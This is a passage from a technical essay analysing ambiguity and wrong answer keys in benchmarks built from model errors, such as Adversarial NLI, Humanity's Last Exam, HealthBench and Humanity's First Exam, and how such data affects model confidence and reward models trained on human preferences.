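The validators' votes at first seem to support the low counts. In the three rounds' development and test sets, validators chose the writer's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% in SNLI and 85.2% in MultiNLI. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, compared with 0.70 in SNLI.

This comparison favors Adversarial NLI, because its development and test sets contain only items that passed the check, while SNLI's figure includes pairs on which the validators overruled the writer. A fair comparison would also include Adversarial NLI's unconfirmed claims, on which at most one of the first two validators can have agreed with the writer. If the confirmed errors in the training set received similar votes to the other confirmed errors, the first two validators agreed with the writer on at most 72% of all claims in the first round and 67% in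 the later rounds.

The claims were therefore considerably more contested than SNLI's pairs before the check removed the most contested ones. Part of the difference may come from the length of the texts, which average 56 words in Adversarial NLI and 14 in SNLI. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they saw more context.

The agreement figures can also be used to calculate how often the first two validators disagreed on items that passed. Agreement was 100% when both sided with the writer and 50% when a third validator had to decide. The first-round average of 86.1% therefore means that about 28% of these items needed a third validator. The figures for the later rounds are 31% and 32%, and working backwards from Fleiss' kappa gives the same results.

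Half of the evenly split items that pass would need a third validator, compared with about 14% of clear items whose validators are right 92% of the time. If the development and test sets contained only these two kinds of item, evenly split items would make up about 40% of the first round and half of the third.

However, writers chose these items for their difficulty, and people may get difficult items wrong more often. Even if no items were ambiguous, the same number would need a third vote if validators were right about 81% of the time in the first round and 76–78% in the later rounds. So the votes are consistent with anything from no ambiguous items to about half. They do show that ordinary readers did not easily agree on the items, despite the experts' low counts.

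Model scores do not narrow the range much either. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that none of their six models exceeded 70% on the third round's development set, while the best ones reached 80–90% on some other NLI datasets. If half the items split people evenly, a perfect reader could expect to score only about 75%. If a model scored 90% without having learned the writers' habits, at most about a fifth of the items could be evenly split, but a score below 70% rules out very little. Madaan and colleagues closely examined model errors on MultiNLI but not on Adversarial NLI, so we can't tell from their analysis how many of the errors on Adversarial NLI were defensible answers.

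About 100 new labels per development item, as in ChaosNLI, would give a much better estimate. ChaosNLI includes no items from Adversarial NLI. Labels for the unconfirmed claims would be just as useful, because they would separate writers' mistakes from minority readings.

### What the training set contains

Confirmed model errors make up a much smaller share of the training set than of the development and test sets. Across the three rounds, the published sets contain about 169,000 examples, and the overall rate of confirmed model errors was 9.52%, which gives about 16,100 confirmed errors. The development and test sets contain 6,400 of these, leaving about 9,700 for the training set, or 6% of its 162,865 examples. This estimate, calculated from the published totals, rises to 7% if Nie and colleagues discarded all the unconfirmed claims, since the error rates would then apply to a larger total.

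On the same assumptions, between 85% and 93% of the training set consists of examples that the model labeled as the writer intended. Nobody checked these examples, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the training data has room for improvement. Most of them seem to be failed attempts to fool the model. In the first round, 29.7% of examples fooled it, or about one in 3.4, which matches the average number of attempts. The remaining examples, at most about 9% of the training set, are claims on which validators overruled the writer.

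The training set should therefore contain about as many evenly split items as the writers submitted. The majority rule never discards an item on which people divide between only two labels. The over-representation calculated above applies mainly to the development and test sets.

The labels on those items are skewed, though, toward the model's answer in the training set and away from it in the development and test sets. Suppose 100 items split people evenly between two labels, and the model gives one of them. About 50 writers will choose the model's label, and their items go into the training set unchecked. Validators will overrule about 25 of the 50 writers who choose the other label, and those items also go into the training set with the model's label. Only the remaining 25 items keep the other label, and the development and test sets draw exclusively from these. At least three-quarters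 of the evenly split items in the training set would therefore have the model's label, compared with none in the development and test sets.

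## Question benchmarks built from what models get wrong

Most tests of current language models compare the model's answer to each question with a reference answer, called the key. In these tests, an ambiguous item takes the form of a question with a disputed key. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, has one about a way to speed up language models, in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects each piece. The question is what share of the draft the large model should accept if the same model does both jobs. The original key was "less than 1", because chips do the two jobs with slightly different arithmetic. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed the key to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, though an engineer who had watched the method run might still defend the old key.

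Some of these benchmarks use the same two steps as Adversarial NLI. Their builders find questions that leading models get wrong, and then people check those questions.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organized *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They invited specialists to write questions, offering a $500,000 prize pool, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Writers first had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model missed it. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed. Writers made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

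Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated and helped refine the questions, and the organizers made the final selection. Unlike in the agreement filters described earlier, the reviewers did not answer the questions independently. They saw the writer's answer and reasoning, and did not have to verify the reasoning fully if that would take more than five minutes, as it often would for questions meant to challenge specialists.

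### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, used human review and AI analysis to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* cites the exam's short reviews as a weakness and reports that FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set.

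Phan and colleagues also had people work through samples of 200 questions in full. After the first audit, they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble. A second audit found an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five points for a sample of 200. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's seems to come from the counting rule. A lone dissenter can be wrong, for example by not knowing an old paper that settles the question.

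*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible answers. The study later dropped 11 questions, some because they were ill-posed, including three that described imaginary universes too loosely to determine one answer. Depending on how much the two groups overlap, between 16% and 27% of the questions had a problem.

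Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and its answer, several models made eight attempts at it, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so the 73% of questions revised or left uncertain is not the exam's error rate.

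The model scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 10 points on the full text-only exam and by 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If those questions produced the whole increase, they made up about 26% of the exam, and most other models' scores imply a similar share. Some revisions only fixed formatting, so the share of questions with a serious fault is probably lower.

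### How much the screening explains

Like the mislabeled items described earlier, a question with a wrong answer key is almost certain to pass a screen for model errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) collected models' answers to 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams, reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys. Humanity's Last Exam used the same criterion to admit multiple-choice questions.

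Two wrong keys in 73 is about 3%. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts also had a wrong key and no model matched it, 2,100 wrong keys would have passed the screen. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that went to review, which is more than five times their share before the screen and close to the 15.4% that the organizers found in the finished exam.

Nobody has measured the share of attempts with wrong keys, and it may have been higher than 3%, because research-level answers are hard to check and writers had a financial reason to submit them. But the share can't have been close to the final error rate unless the review was very effective. If 15% of attempts had a wrong key, those questions would have made up 81% of what passed the screen. To reduce that to 15%, reviewers would have had to reject about 96% of the wrong keys while keeping all the sound questions, which is unlikely for a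 review that did not require a full check.

The thin review still matters. In the 3% example, reviewers who caught four-fifths of the wrong keys would have reduced the share of wrong keys from 16% to under 4%. Without the screen, the share would have been 3%. Either change alone would have prevented most of the errors, so it makes little sense to divide the error rate between the screen and the review.

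The screen also seems to have let in many easy questions that looked hard only because their answer keys were wrong. All seven models for which Zhai and colleagues list scores did better on the repaired questions than on the revised exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on the repaired questions and 43% overall. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this gap, because the repair teams could consult model answers and the full exam seems to include the questions left as uncertain.

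Most of the faults were label errors rather than ambiguity. In each of the five subjects where Zhai and colleagues made repairs, plainly incorrect answers accounted for at least about 70% of the faults in answers. In one medical question, the key placed the damage behind an eye-muscle paralysis in the wrong part of the brainstem. Ambiguous questions are more likely to be among the 689 uncertain ones, which include questions that experts could not agree on or whose answers depended on unusual assumptions. But the size of that group does not measure ambiguity, because the team did not try to repair engineering or humanities questions, and most of those that did not pass unchanged were also placed there.

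### HealthBench's two subsets

Researchers can use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, to compare items selected because models fail on them with items selected because humans agree on them. A model writes the next reply in a conversation, and a second model grades it against criteria written by physicians. In an example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, a woman with diabetes is afraid of needles. A reply earns six points for addressing her fear and loses eight for inventing clinical information.

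The Hard subset contains 1,000 conversations on which leading models had low average scores. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes them as cases of "high clinical complexity and ambiguity". The Consensus subset keeps only 34 criteria that physicians strongly agreed on, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary. It covers the 3,671 conversations in which a good reply should meet at least one of these criteria. Consensus mainly selects criteria rather than conversations, and the same conversation can be in both subsets.

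OpenAI published these scores with GPT-5 in 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

The same models perform very differently on the two subsets. GPT-4o failed completely on one and met almost nine-tenths of the requirements in the other. Ambiguity is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that the agreed criteria tend to cover basic behavior that most models have learned.

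More recent scores are hard to compare with these because the grading may have changed. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 33.1 on Hard in June 2026 after adjusting for reply length, and 31.1 without the adjustment. Both are well below GPT-5's score, but the site does not record which model graded the replies.

The choice of grader can change scores substantially. In February 2026, Inspect Evals reran three older models on 250 conversations from each set, using a small, cheap grader. Scores on the full set stayed within about five points of the originals. On Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 2% to 20.5% and o1's from 8% to 18%. On Consensus, their error rates rose from 12% to 22% and from 8% to 20%, respectively. A grader that makes more random mistakes would pull scores on both subsets toward the middle like this. Selection may have added to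 the increase on Hard, because some conversations could have been included due to unluckily low grades, which a new grader would not repeat.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined how often physicians agreed when grading replies. The data cover 186 physicians and 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. All the criteria came from the agreed list of 34, so physicians who agree on what a good reply should do can still disagree about whether a particular reply does it. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses these criteria to train a model, calls them "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters", a description that fits the criteria better than the grades.

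Differences in how strictly individual physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed in 28% of cases where a conversation lacked context or had unclear wording, but in only about 13% of cases where the medical evidence was uncertain, the same rate as where there was no uncertainty. This may be because physicians can easily agree that a reply should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently.

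Borgohain and Mariathas do not report a separate disagreement rate for Hard. They found more disagreement over replies that physicians often failed than over replies that almost everyone passed, which suggests that the rate would be higher for Hard. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, because near-unanimous grades leave little room for disagreement. About 94% of cases had only two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas cannot separate stable differences of opinion from careless grading.

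### How Humanity's First Exam checked its questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes miss. Typical tasks are counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture and naming the colors of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers tried each new question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong.

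This screen is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. If each model misses a clear question 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, the question has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts, but almost no chance that six models all miss it. A looser screen therefore keeps more clear questions alongside the faulty ones.

The researchers then wrote four variants of each question, for example by changing names or colors, and kept only variants that at least one of seven models had missed. This produced 315 families of five questions each. Four people who had not worked on a family answered its original question using only pen and paper or a blank document. They were right 80.3% of the time and typically took about a minute and a half. Kelly and colleagues removed the 64 families where fewer than three of the four people had solved the original question.

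This removed some hard questions but would not have removed every ambiguous one. When people are evenly split between two answers, at least three out of four will match the key 31% of the time. The researchers therefore audited the remaining 251 families and removed 115 more because of ambiguity, wrong keys, grading problems or variants that changed the task. They also dropped one variant from each of the 136 families left, for a final total of 544 questions.

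The audit found problems that the human answers had not revealed. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person and only four to the question or key. Yet 46% of the families that had passed the human test failed the audit. Some of those had faults only in the variants or the automatic grading, which the human test did not cover, but the difference is large enough to show that a high human score is not sufficient evidence that a family is sound.

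Most model errors on the final test seem to be real mistakes. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and an AI judge considered only 3% of all the wrong answers possibly correct or defensible. Models did no better on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that three had solved (93%). By contrast, people and models struggled with the same items in an earlier set of 160 two-choice questions about the best explanation for a situation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that people got 48.7% right on items that at least three-quarters of models had failed, and 84.6% on items that at least three-quarters had solved. The paper attributes this to shared difficulty, but disputed answer keys would also push human accuracy toward 50%.

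Some doubtful questions may remain in Humanity's First Exam, because no outside group answered the variants, which make up three-quarters of it. In one family, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions produced 11 failures in total. The variant had passed the audit, and it may reveal a weakness the models share. Having four new people answer it would be an easy way to check whether the question itself is at fault.

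### The highest score a perfect model can expect

Suppose a share *s* of the questions in a test split people evenly between two answers, and the key records one of the two at random. A model that knows exactly how people would answer still can't tell which answer the key contains, so it gets half of these questions right on average. If it gets everything else right,

expected score = 1 − s/2

If 20% of a test's questions are ambiguous, a model that answers all the others correctly and has an even chance of being marked right on the ambiguous ones has an expected score of 90%. On a test of 1,000 questions, two such models would often differ by about a point if they guessed independently on the 200 ambiguous ones.

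The key is not random if the builder kept only questions that an adversary model got wrong, because it then always holds the answer that the adversary did not give. If a later model gives the adversary's answer on a share *r* of the ambiguous questions and gets everything else right,

expected score = 1 − rs

A model that chooses independently of the adversary has an *r* of 0.5 and again scores 90%. One that matches the adversary's choice 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that always matches it scores 80%. A model that always chooses the opposite answer scores 100%, although it is no more capable than the others. This effect could have contributed to the changes in model rankings that Phang and colleagues saw after AFLite filtering.

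Wrong keys lower a perfect model's score more than evenly split questions do, because the model gets every wrongly keyed question wrong. A model that knew all the correct answers would score about 85% if the 15.4% disagreement rate for Humanity's Last Exam came entirely from wrong keys. It would average about 92% if the disagreement came entirely from questions split evenly between two answers, with the key picked at random.

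The formula can also turn a model's score into an upper limit on the share of evenly split questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on Humanity's First Exam, so at most about 4.4% of the exam's questions can be evenly split, unless the model was lucky or its answers influenced the keys. Such influence could have happened because Kelly and colleagues used answers from some of the tested models in their audit.

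The rate at which HealthBench's physicians disagree is consistent with a range of ceilings on how often a model can match a physician's grade. Two physicians would disagree 22.5% of the time if 45% of cases were evenly split and the rest unanimous, or if every case split physicians 87 to 13. A model that knew these splits perfectly would match a randomly chosen physician 77.5% of the time in the first situation and 87% in the second. Two grades per case are too few to determine which situation is closer to the truth.

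Removing all ambiguous questions raises the highest achievable score to 100%, but the test then no longer measures how a model handles ambiguity. For example, a high score on HealthBench Consensus is weak evidence of how a model behaves when physicians disagree about what a good reply should contain.

### Fixed benchmarks and moving targets

Samuel Bowman and George Dahl oppose building fixed benchmarks from questions that models get wrong. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, they argue that such a benchmark can reward a model for making different mistakes instead of fewer. Suppose an old model misses 100 of 1,000 questions, and those 100 become the test. A new model that misses 100 of the other 900 scores 100%. A second new model that misses only 50 of the 1,000, all among the old model's mistakes, scores 50% and ranks lower, even though it makes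 half as many mistakes overall.

They also object that the search removes questions testing skills the adversary has already mastered, even if those skills are essential to the task. A later model could lose one of these skills without scoring lower. In a 2022 keynote, Bowman accepted that adversarial collection is useful for producing training data, finding weaknesses and comparing live models directly, but he objected to keeping the collected questions as a fixed test for future models.

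Researchers who build adversarial datasets often reply that they never intended the datasets to stay fixed. Nie and colleagues presented their method as a "moving target", with new rounds as models improve, and Dynabench was designed for the same purpose. Phan and colleagues plan HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of their exam, and Kelly and colleagues call for continual updates to tests like theirs.

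New rounds partly address the objection, because each one can use current models as adversaries and cover weaknesses that earlier rounds missed. But researchers keep using the old rounds. Madaan and colleagues, for example, tested models on Adversarial NLI about five years after its release. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, since each round has its own questions and adversary.

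Updating a test also makes errors and ambiguity harder to control. As the adversary improves, *e* falls, and the condition for over-representing ambiguous items, *q* greater than *e*, becomes easier to meet. About 19% of attempts passed the original screen for Humanity's Last Exam. If only 5% passed a new screen against better models and 3% of attempts still had wrong answer keys, questions with wrong keys would make up 60% of those sent to review. Each update therefore needs a more thorough review than the last.

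Humanity's First Exam reduces some of these problems through its loose screen and its audit. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so few are scored on their own past mistakes. However, of the seven models used to select variants, three were from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes, this panel would select more questions that are difficult for Google's and Anthropic's later models. OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place, but they may just be better at these tasks. Comparing scores on questions that only one company's models had missed would show how much the panel affected the ranking.

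## What models learn from the skewed data

A model trained on adversarial data with too many ambiguous items, each given only one label, should learn minority readings and noise. If the data has too few ambiguous items, the model should learn to answer them with confidence.

### What each bias should teach

Recording one label per item does not by itself distort what a model learns. Suppose a training set contains many similar items on which 70% of annotators would choose neutral and 30% entailment, and one randomly chosen annotator labels each. About 70% of the labels will be neutral, and a model that cannot tell the items apart minimizes its average loss by giving neutral a probability of about 70%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) reports a consistent result for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Models trained with reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with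 one label each predicted the distribution of preferences better than models fine-tuned on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each. Both groups used 50,000 labels, but their training methods differed.

A disagreement search changes this because it never records the adversary's answer as the label. If the adversary answers neutral on all of these items, the search keeps only the ones labeled entailment. A new model trained on them would learn to predict entailment with certainty, though only 30% of people would choose it. If the adversary's answers vary unpredictably on evenly split items, the recorded labels look random, and the new model should learn to predict with low confidence.

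An agreement filter should make a model more confident. A model that answers every clear item correctly but cannot tell clear items from evenly split ones has to give its preferred answer the same probability every time. The best probability is the share of training labels that match that answer. In the earlier pool of 1,000 items, that share is 90% from the clear items plus half of the 10% that are evenly split, or 95%.

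| Training set | Ambiguous share | Confidence the model learns | KL divergence on an evenly split item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement search only (model with 10% errors) | 36% | 82% | 0.4 bits |
| Whole pool | 10% | 95% | 1.2 bits |
| Agreement filter only (three of three) | 2.7% | 99% | 2.1 bits |

All three models would give the same answers, so they would have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence. Real models can detect some ambiguous items, which would make these differences smaller.

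### Li and Michael's three models

Li and Michael looked for these effects by training RoBERTa-large on three sets of NLI data. They trained the naturalistic model on SNLI and MultiNLI (about 943,000 examples), the adversarial model on the 162,865 training examples of Adversarial NLI, and the combined model on all of this data. They chose which version of each model to keep based on its accuracy on the development sets of its own training data.

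The researchers wanted data that was adversarial for the model they trained. A footnote in their paper names BERT-large as the adversary, but it was used only in the first round, which supplied about 10% of the training examples. RoBERTa-large was therefore a suitable model to train.

They tested all three models on the 3,113 ChaosNLI items from SNLI and MultiNLI, each of which has 100 labels, and sorted the results by how much the annotators agreed. They measured accuracy both as the chance that the model's answer matched a randomly chosen annotator's and as whether it matched the most common label.

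Neither measure showed a clear difference between the models. All three came close to human accuracy on the items with the most and the least agreement, and fell further below it on items with intermediate agreement. Li and Michael point out that accuracy on the most ambiguous items is already close to chance, so poor training data could hardly lower it. There were also too few items on which fewer than half of the annotators chose the most common label to support any conclusion.

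The models did differ in confidence. Li and Michael measured this with perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy in bits, or roughly the number of labels a model spreads its probability across. A model that puts all its probability on one label has a perplexity of 1, and one that gives entailment and neutral 50% each has a perplexity of 2. The adversarial model had extremely low perplexity on many more items than the other two models did, and its perplexity rose less as people disagreed more about the label.

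The adversarial model's predictions were much further from the annotators' label distributions, and its KL divergence grew faster as the entropy of those distributions increased. Li and Michael conclude that the biases in adversarial collection led to overconfidence on ambiguous items more than to wrong answers on clear ones.

The calibration results were similar but weaker. When the adversarial model gave its answer a probability above 80%, it was significantly worse calibrated than the others on SNLI items. On MultiNLI items, the difference was borderline and appeared only at the highest confidence levels. Scoring against the most common label instead of a random annotator's gave similar results.

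The combined model behaved like the naturalistic one, so adding naturalistic data to the training set removed the extra overconfidence. Some overconfidence remained, since even the naturalistic model's perplexity rose more slowly than people's. Li and Michael see no reason for alarm about common practice because developers usually train on both kinds of data.

### Possible causes of the overconfidence

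The agreement filter hardly affected Adversarial NLI's training set. Validators never saw most of the examples, and the majority rule that Nie and colleagues used never discards an item that divides people between only two labels. This weakens Li and Michael's main hypothesis, which is that the filter left the adversarial model with too few ambiguous items to learn from.

The rule also removes few other ambiguous items. If an item divides people evenly among all three labels, the model and the writer disagree only two-thirds of the time. In those cases, the validators give three different labels 22% of the time, so the rule would discard only about 15% of such items. If the training set contains few ambiguous items, the main reason must be that writers submitted few, which Li and Michael also consider possible.

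The labels on the ambiguous items could be part of the problem, even if ambiguous items are not scarce. By the earlier estimate, at least three-quarters of the evenly split items in the training set have the adversary's label. A new RoBERTa model might be able to predict that label because it resembles the adversary. If so, it would learn to give the label a probability of at least 75% where people are split 50 to 50.

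Another possible explanation is domain shift, where a model is tested on a different kind of text than it was trained on. Adversarial NLI's texts are mostly paragraphs, while SNLI's are photo captions. Li and Michael mention this explanation but note that domain shift should also have lowered accuracy, and they found no clear drop.

ChaosNLI is poorly suited to finding one, because it includes only SNLI and MultiNLI items on which the original annotators split three to two. Nie and colleagues had already tested RoBERTa on the full SNLI test set and on MultiNLI's two development sets, one with the same genres as MultiNLI's training data and one with different genres.

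| RoBERTa's training data | SNLI | MultiNLI, same genres | MultiNLI, different genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 92.6% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Adversarial NLI only | 83.5% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| All three, plus the fact-checking dataset FEVER | 92.6% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

Training only on Adversarial NLI lowered accuracy on the full sets, more than doubling the error rate on SNLI and raising it by almost half on MultiNLI. If a well-calibrated model loses nine points of accuracy and stays as confident as before, its confidence is nine points too high, even if no item is ambiguous. Accuracy fell about twice as much on SNLI as on MultiNLI, which matches Li and Michael's finding that calibration was clearly worse only on SNLI.

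Domain shift does not explain everything, however. All three of Li and Michael's models came close to human accuracy on the ChaosNLI items where the 100 annotators largely agreed. A nine-point loss spread evenly over SNLI should have been visible on those items. Domain shift would explain why the adversarial model's confidence was less justified, but not why it was higher than the naturalistic model's on the same items.

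The adversarial model's higher confidence may have come from its smaller training set, since the naturalistic model had almost six times as many examples. A network trained repeatedly on a smaller set can learn to label nearly all of it correctly, and after that it can reduce its loss only by giving those labels even higher probabilities. Choosing a version of the model by accuracy doesn't prevent this. Li and Michael acknowledge that size may also explain why the combined model behaved like the naturalistic one, because only 15% of its training data was adversarial.

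Li and Michael's experiment is good evidence that a model trained only on Adversarial NLI is overconfident about ambiguous items from other datasets, but weak evidence that the agreement filter causes the overconfidence.

### Randomized and repeated collection

Two larger studies compared adversarial and ordinary training data more carefully, but measured accuracy instead of confidence. In their randomized study of question writing, Kaushik and colleagues trained models on question sets of equal size, including one of ordinary questions, one of questions that had fooled the adversary, and one sampled at random from all the questions written against it. They tested the models on adversarial datasets and on 12 ordinary question-answering datasets. Training on adversarial questions improved accuracy on the adversarial datasets but not on the ordinary ones.

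Over-sampling ambiguous questions could teach a model minority readings. That might raise its scores on adversarial tests, where the recorded answers to ambiguous questions are also ones the adversary did not give, and lower its scores on ordinary tests. But a model that had learned skills needed mainly for adversarial questions would show the same pattern.

The study provides little evidence about under-sampling because it didn't filter individual questions by agreement. Comparing the questions that fooled the model with the random sample helps isolate the effect of the search. But the search selects hard questions and wrong answers along with ambiguous questions, and a score against one reference answer cannot separate their effects.

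In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked whether adversarial data becomes more useful over many rounds. They limited the task to ten paragraphs and two labels, entailment and non-entailment. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds.

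For the test, researchers wrote 1,000 new examples about the same paragraphs without using a model. Training on the ordinary hypotheses gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on hypotheses written against the updated adversary was the most accurate, at 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary hypotheses, so that model's accuracy was about 79%.

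The advantage also carried over to a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with the updated adversary's data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. It did not carry over to other NLI datasets, where all the versions of RoBERTa had similar accuracy. Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial hypotheses were more varied and complex, and that their wording revealed fewer labels. These differences probably explain much of the benefit.

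All three groups' hypotheses went through the same agreement filter. A hypothesis passed if three validators gave it the same label, or if four out of five did after an initial disagreement. A hypothesis that split people evenly between two labels would pass about 44% of the time. The researchers also removed 21 test examples for which nine or fewer of 15 workers had chosen the correct label. The study therefore shows that filtered adversarial data can be better for training than filtered ordinary data, at least for clear questions about familiar texts, but not how the filter affects a model's confidence.

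The number of hypotheses that failed the filter helps show whether people turn to arguable items when they try to fool a model. Validators checked every hypothesis, including unsuccessful attempts.

| How workers wrote | Hypotheses written | Hypotheses kept | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 30% |
| Against a fixed model | 11,000 | 7,102 | 35% |
| Against an updated model | 11,000 | 6,911 | 37% |

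Validators disagreed more often about the hypotheses written against a model. With this many hypotheses, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, unless a few careless workers caused it. In AdVQA, by contrast, people agreed more about adversarial questions than about ordinary ones, though its figures describe the data after its check. The adversarial hypotheses were also longer and harder to read, and the researchers discarded any that more than one worker had flagged as malformed. Some of the extra discards may therefore have been hard or badly written rather than ambiguous.

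### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what the filter does, researchers would need to train models on filtered and unfiltered samples of equal size from the same pool. Nie and colleagues came closest, training on equal numbers of verified model errors and unverified examples. They found the verified errors much more useful. In the later rounds, accuracy after training on unverified examples dropped to chance.

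But the two samples differed in more than validation. The adversary labeled most of the unverified examples in Adversarial NLI as the writer intended, so these examples also tend to be easier. The development set contains only items that the adversary got wrong, which puts a model at a disadvantage if the adversary's answers match the labels in most of its training examples. Nie and colleagues also measured only accuracy.

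Wallace and colleagues' procedure would be a good basis for a cleaner test, provided that the discarded hypotheses still exist. Researchers could make four training sets of about 6,900 hypotheses each:

- a random sample of everything written without a model
- a sample of the hypotheses written without a model that passed the filter
- a random sample of everything written against the updated model
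- the hypotheses written against the updated model that passed the filter

Every hypothesis would get the label of one randomly chosen validator. Using the same rule for every label means the filtered sets would differ only in which items they contain. The researchers would then train four models with the same procedure and test them on a few hundred new, unfiltered hypotheses about the same paragraphs. Each new hypothesis would have about 100 labels.

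If the agreement filter causes overconfidence, both models trained on filtered data should be more confident than the two trained on unfiltered data about hypotheses people disagree about. Higher confidence on clear hypotheses would not be evidence of overconfidence, since the filter also removes careless labels. If writing against a model produces too many ambiguous items, the model trained on the unfiltered adversarial set should be the least confident. Domain shift could not explain any difference, because the paragraphs are the same in training and testing. A fifth set, containing only the attempts that fooled the model, would show the effect of discarding failed attempts.

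### Training on people's preferences

Developers of chatbots face a similar choice when they collect preferences. They typically ask people which of two responses is better, train a reward model to predict the choice, and then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If annotators disagree, the developers can drop the pair, record the majority's choice or keep every vote.

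In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied individual annotators' votes in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, not counting pairs for which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, style or an underspecified request. For example, one person wanted a full explanation of whether to give a gold or silver necklace, and another wanted a short answer. HelpSteer2's original public release left out the samples with high disagreement.

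Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority choice | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority choice | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
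| Annotators disagreed | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Annotators strongly preferred different responses | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models were about as confident when people disagreed as when they agreed. Training on all the votes made the MultiPref model about 12 points less confident on agreed pairs and 13 to 14 points less confident on contested ones. It had learned how often people disagree in general, but not which pairs they disagree about. Keeping ambiguous items in the training data may therefore lower a model's confidence overall without making it much less confident on ambiguous items than on clear ones.

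Part of the problem is the design of the reward model. The usual version, called a Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a single score *r* and calculates

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If three out of four annotators prefer A, the model fits their votes when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's. If the training data records only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the model toward certainty. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that even with all the votes, the model can represent disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. Equal scores can mean that everyone finds the two responses equally good, or that half of people strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

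Zhang and colleagues tried models that predict a range of scores for each response. They measured how often a model was less certain about a contested pair than about an agreed one; guessing would give 50%. For MultiPref, their best version scored 62%, compared with 44% to 46% for the ordinary models they trained, and it predicted which response people preferred just as well. For HelpSteer2, the best version scored 65%, compared with 48% to 49% for the ordinary models.

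When a model predicts a range of scores for each response, votes between pairs of responses cannot determine how widely those scores should spread. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. They solve this problem by adding rough ratings of individual responses, such as good, normal or bad.

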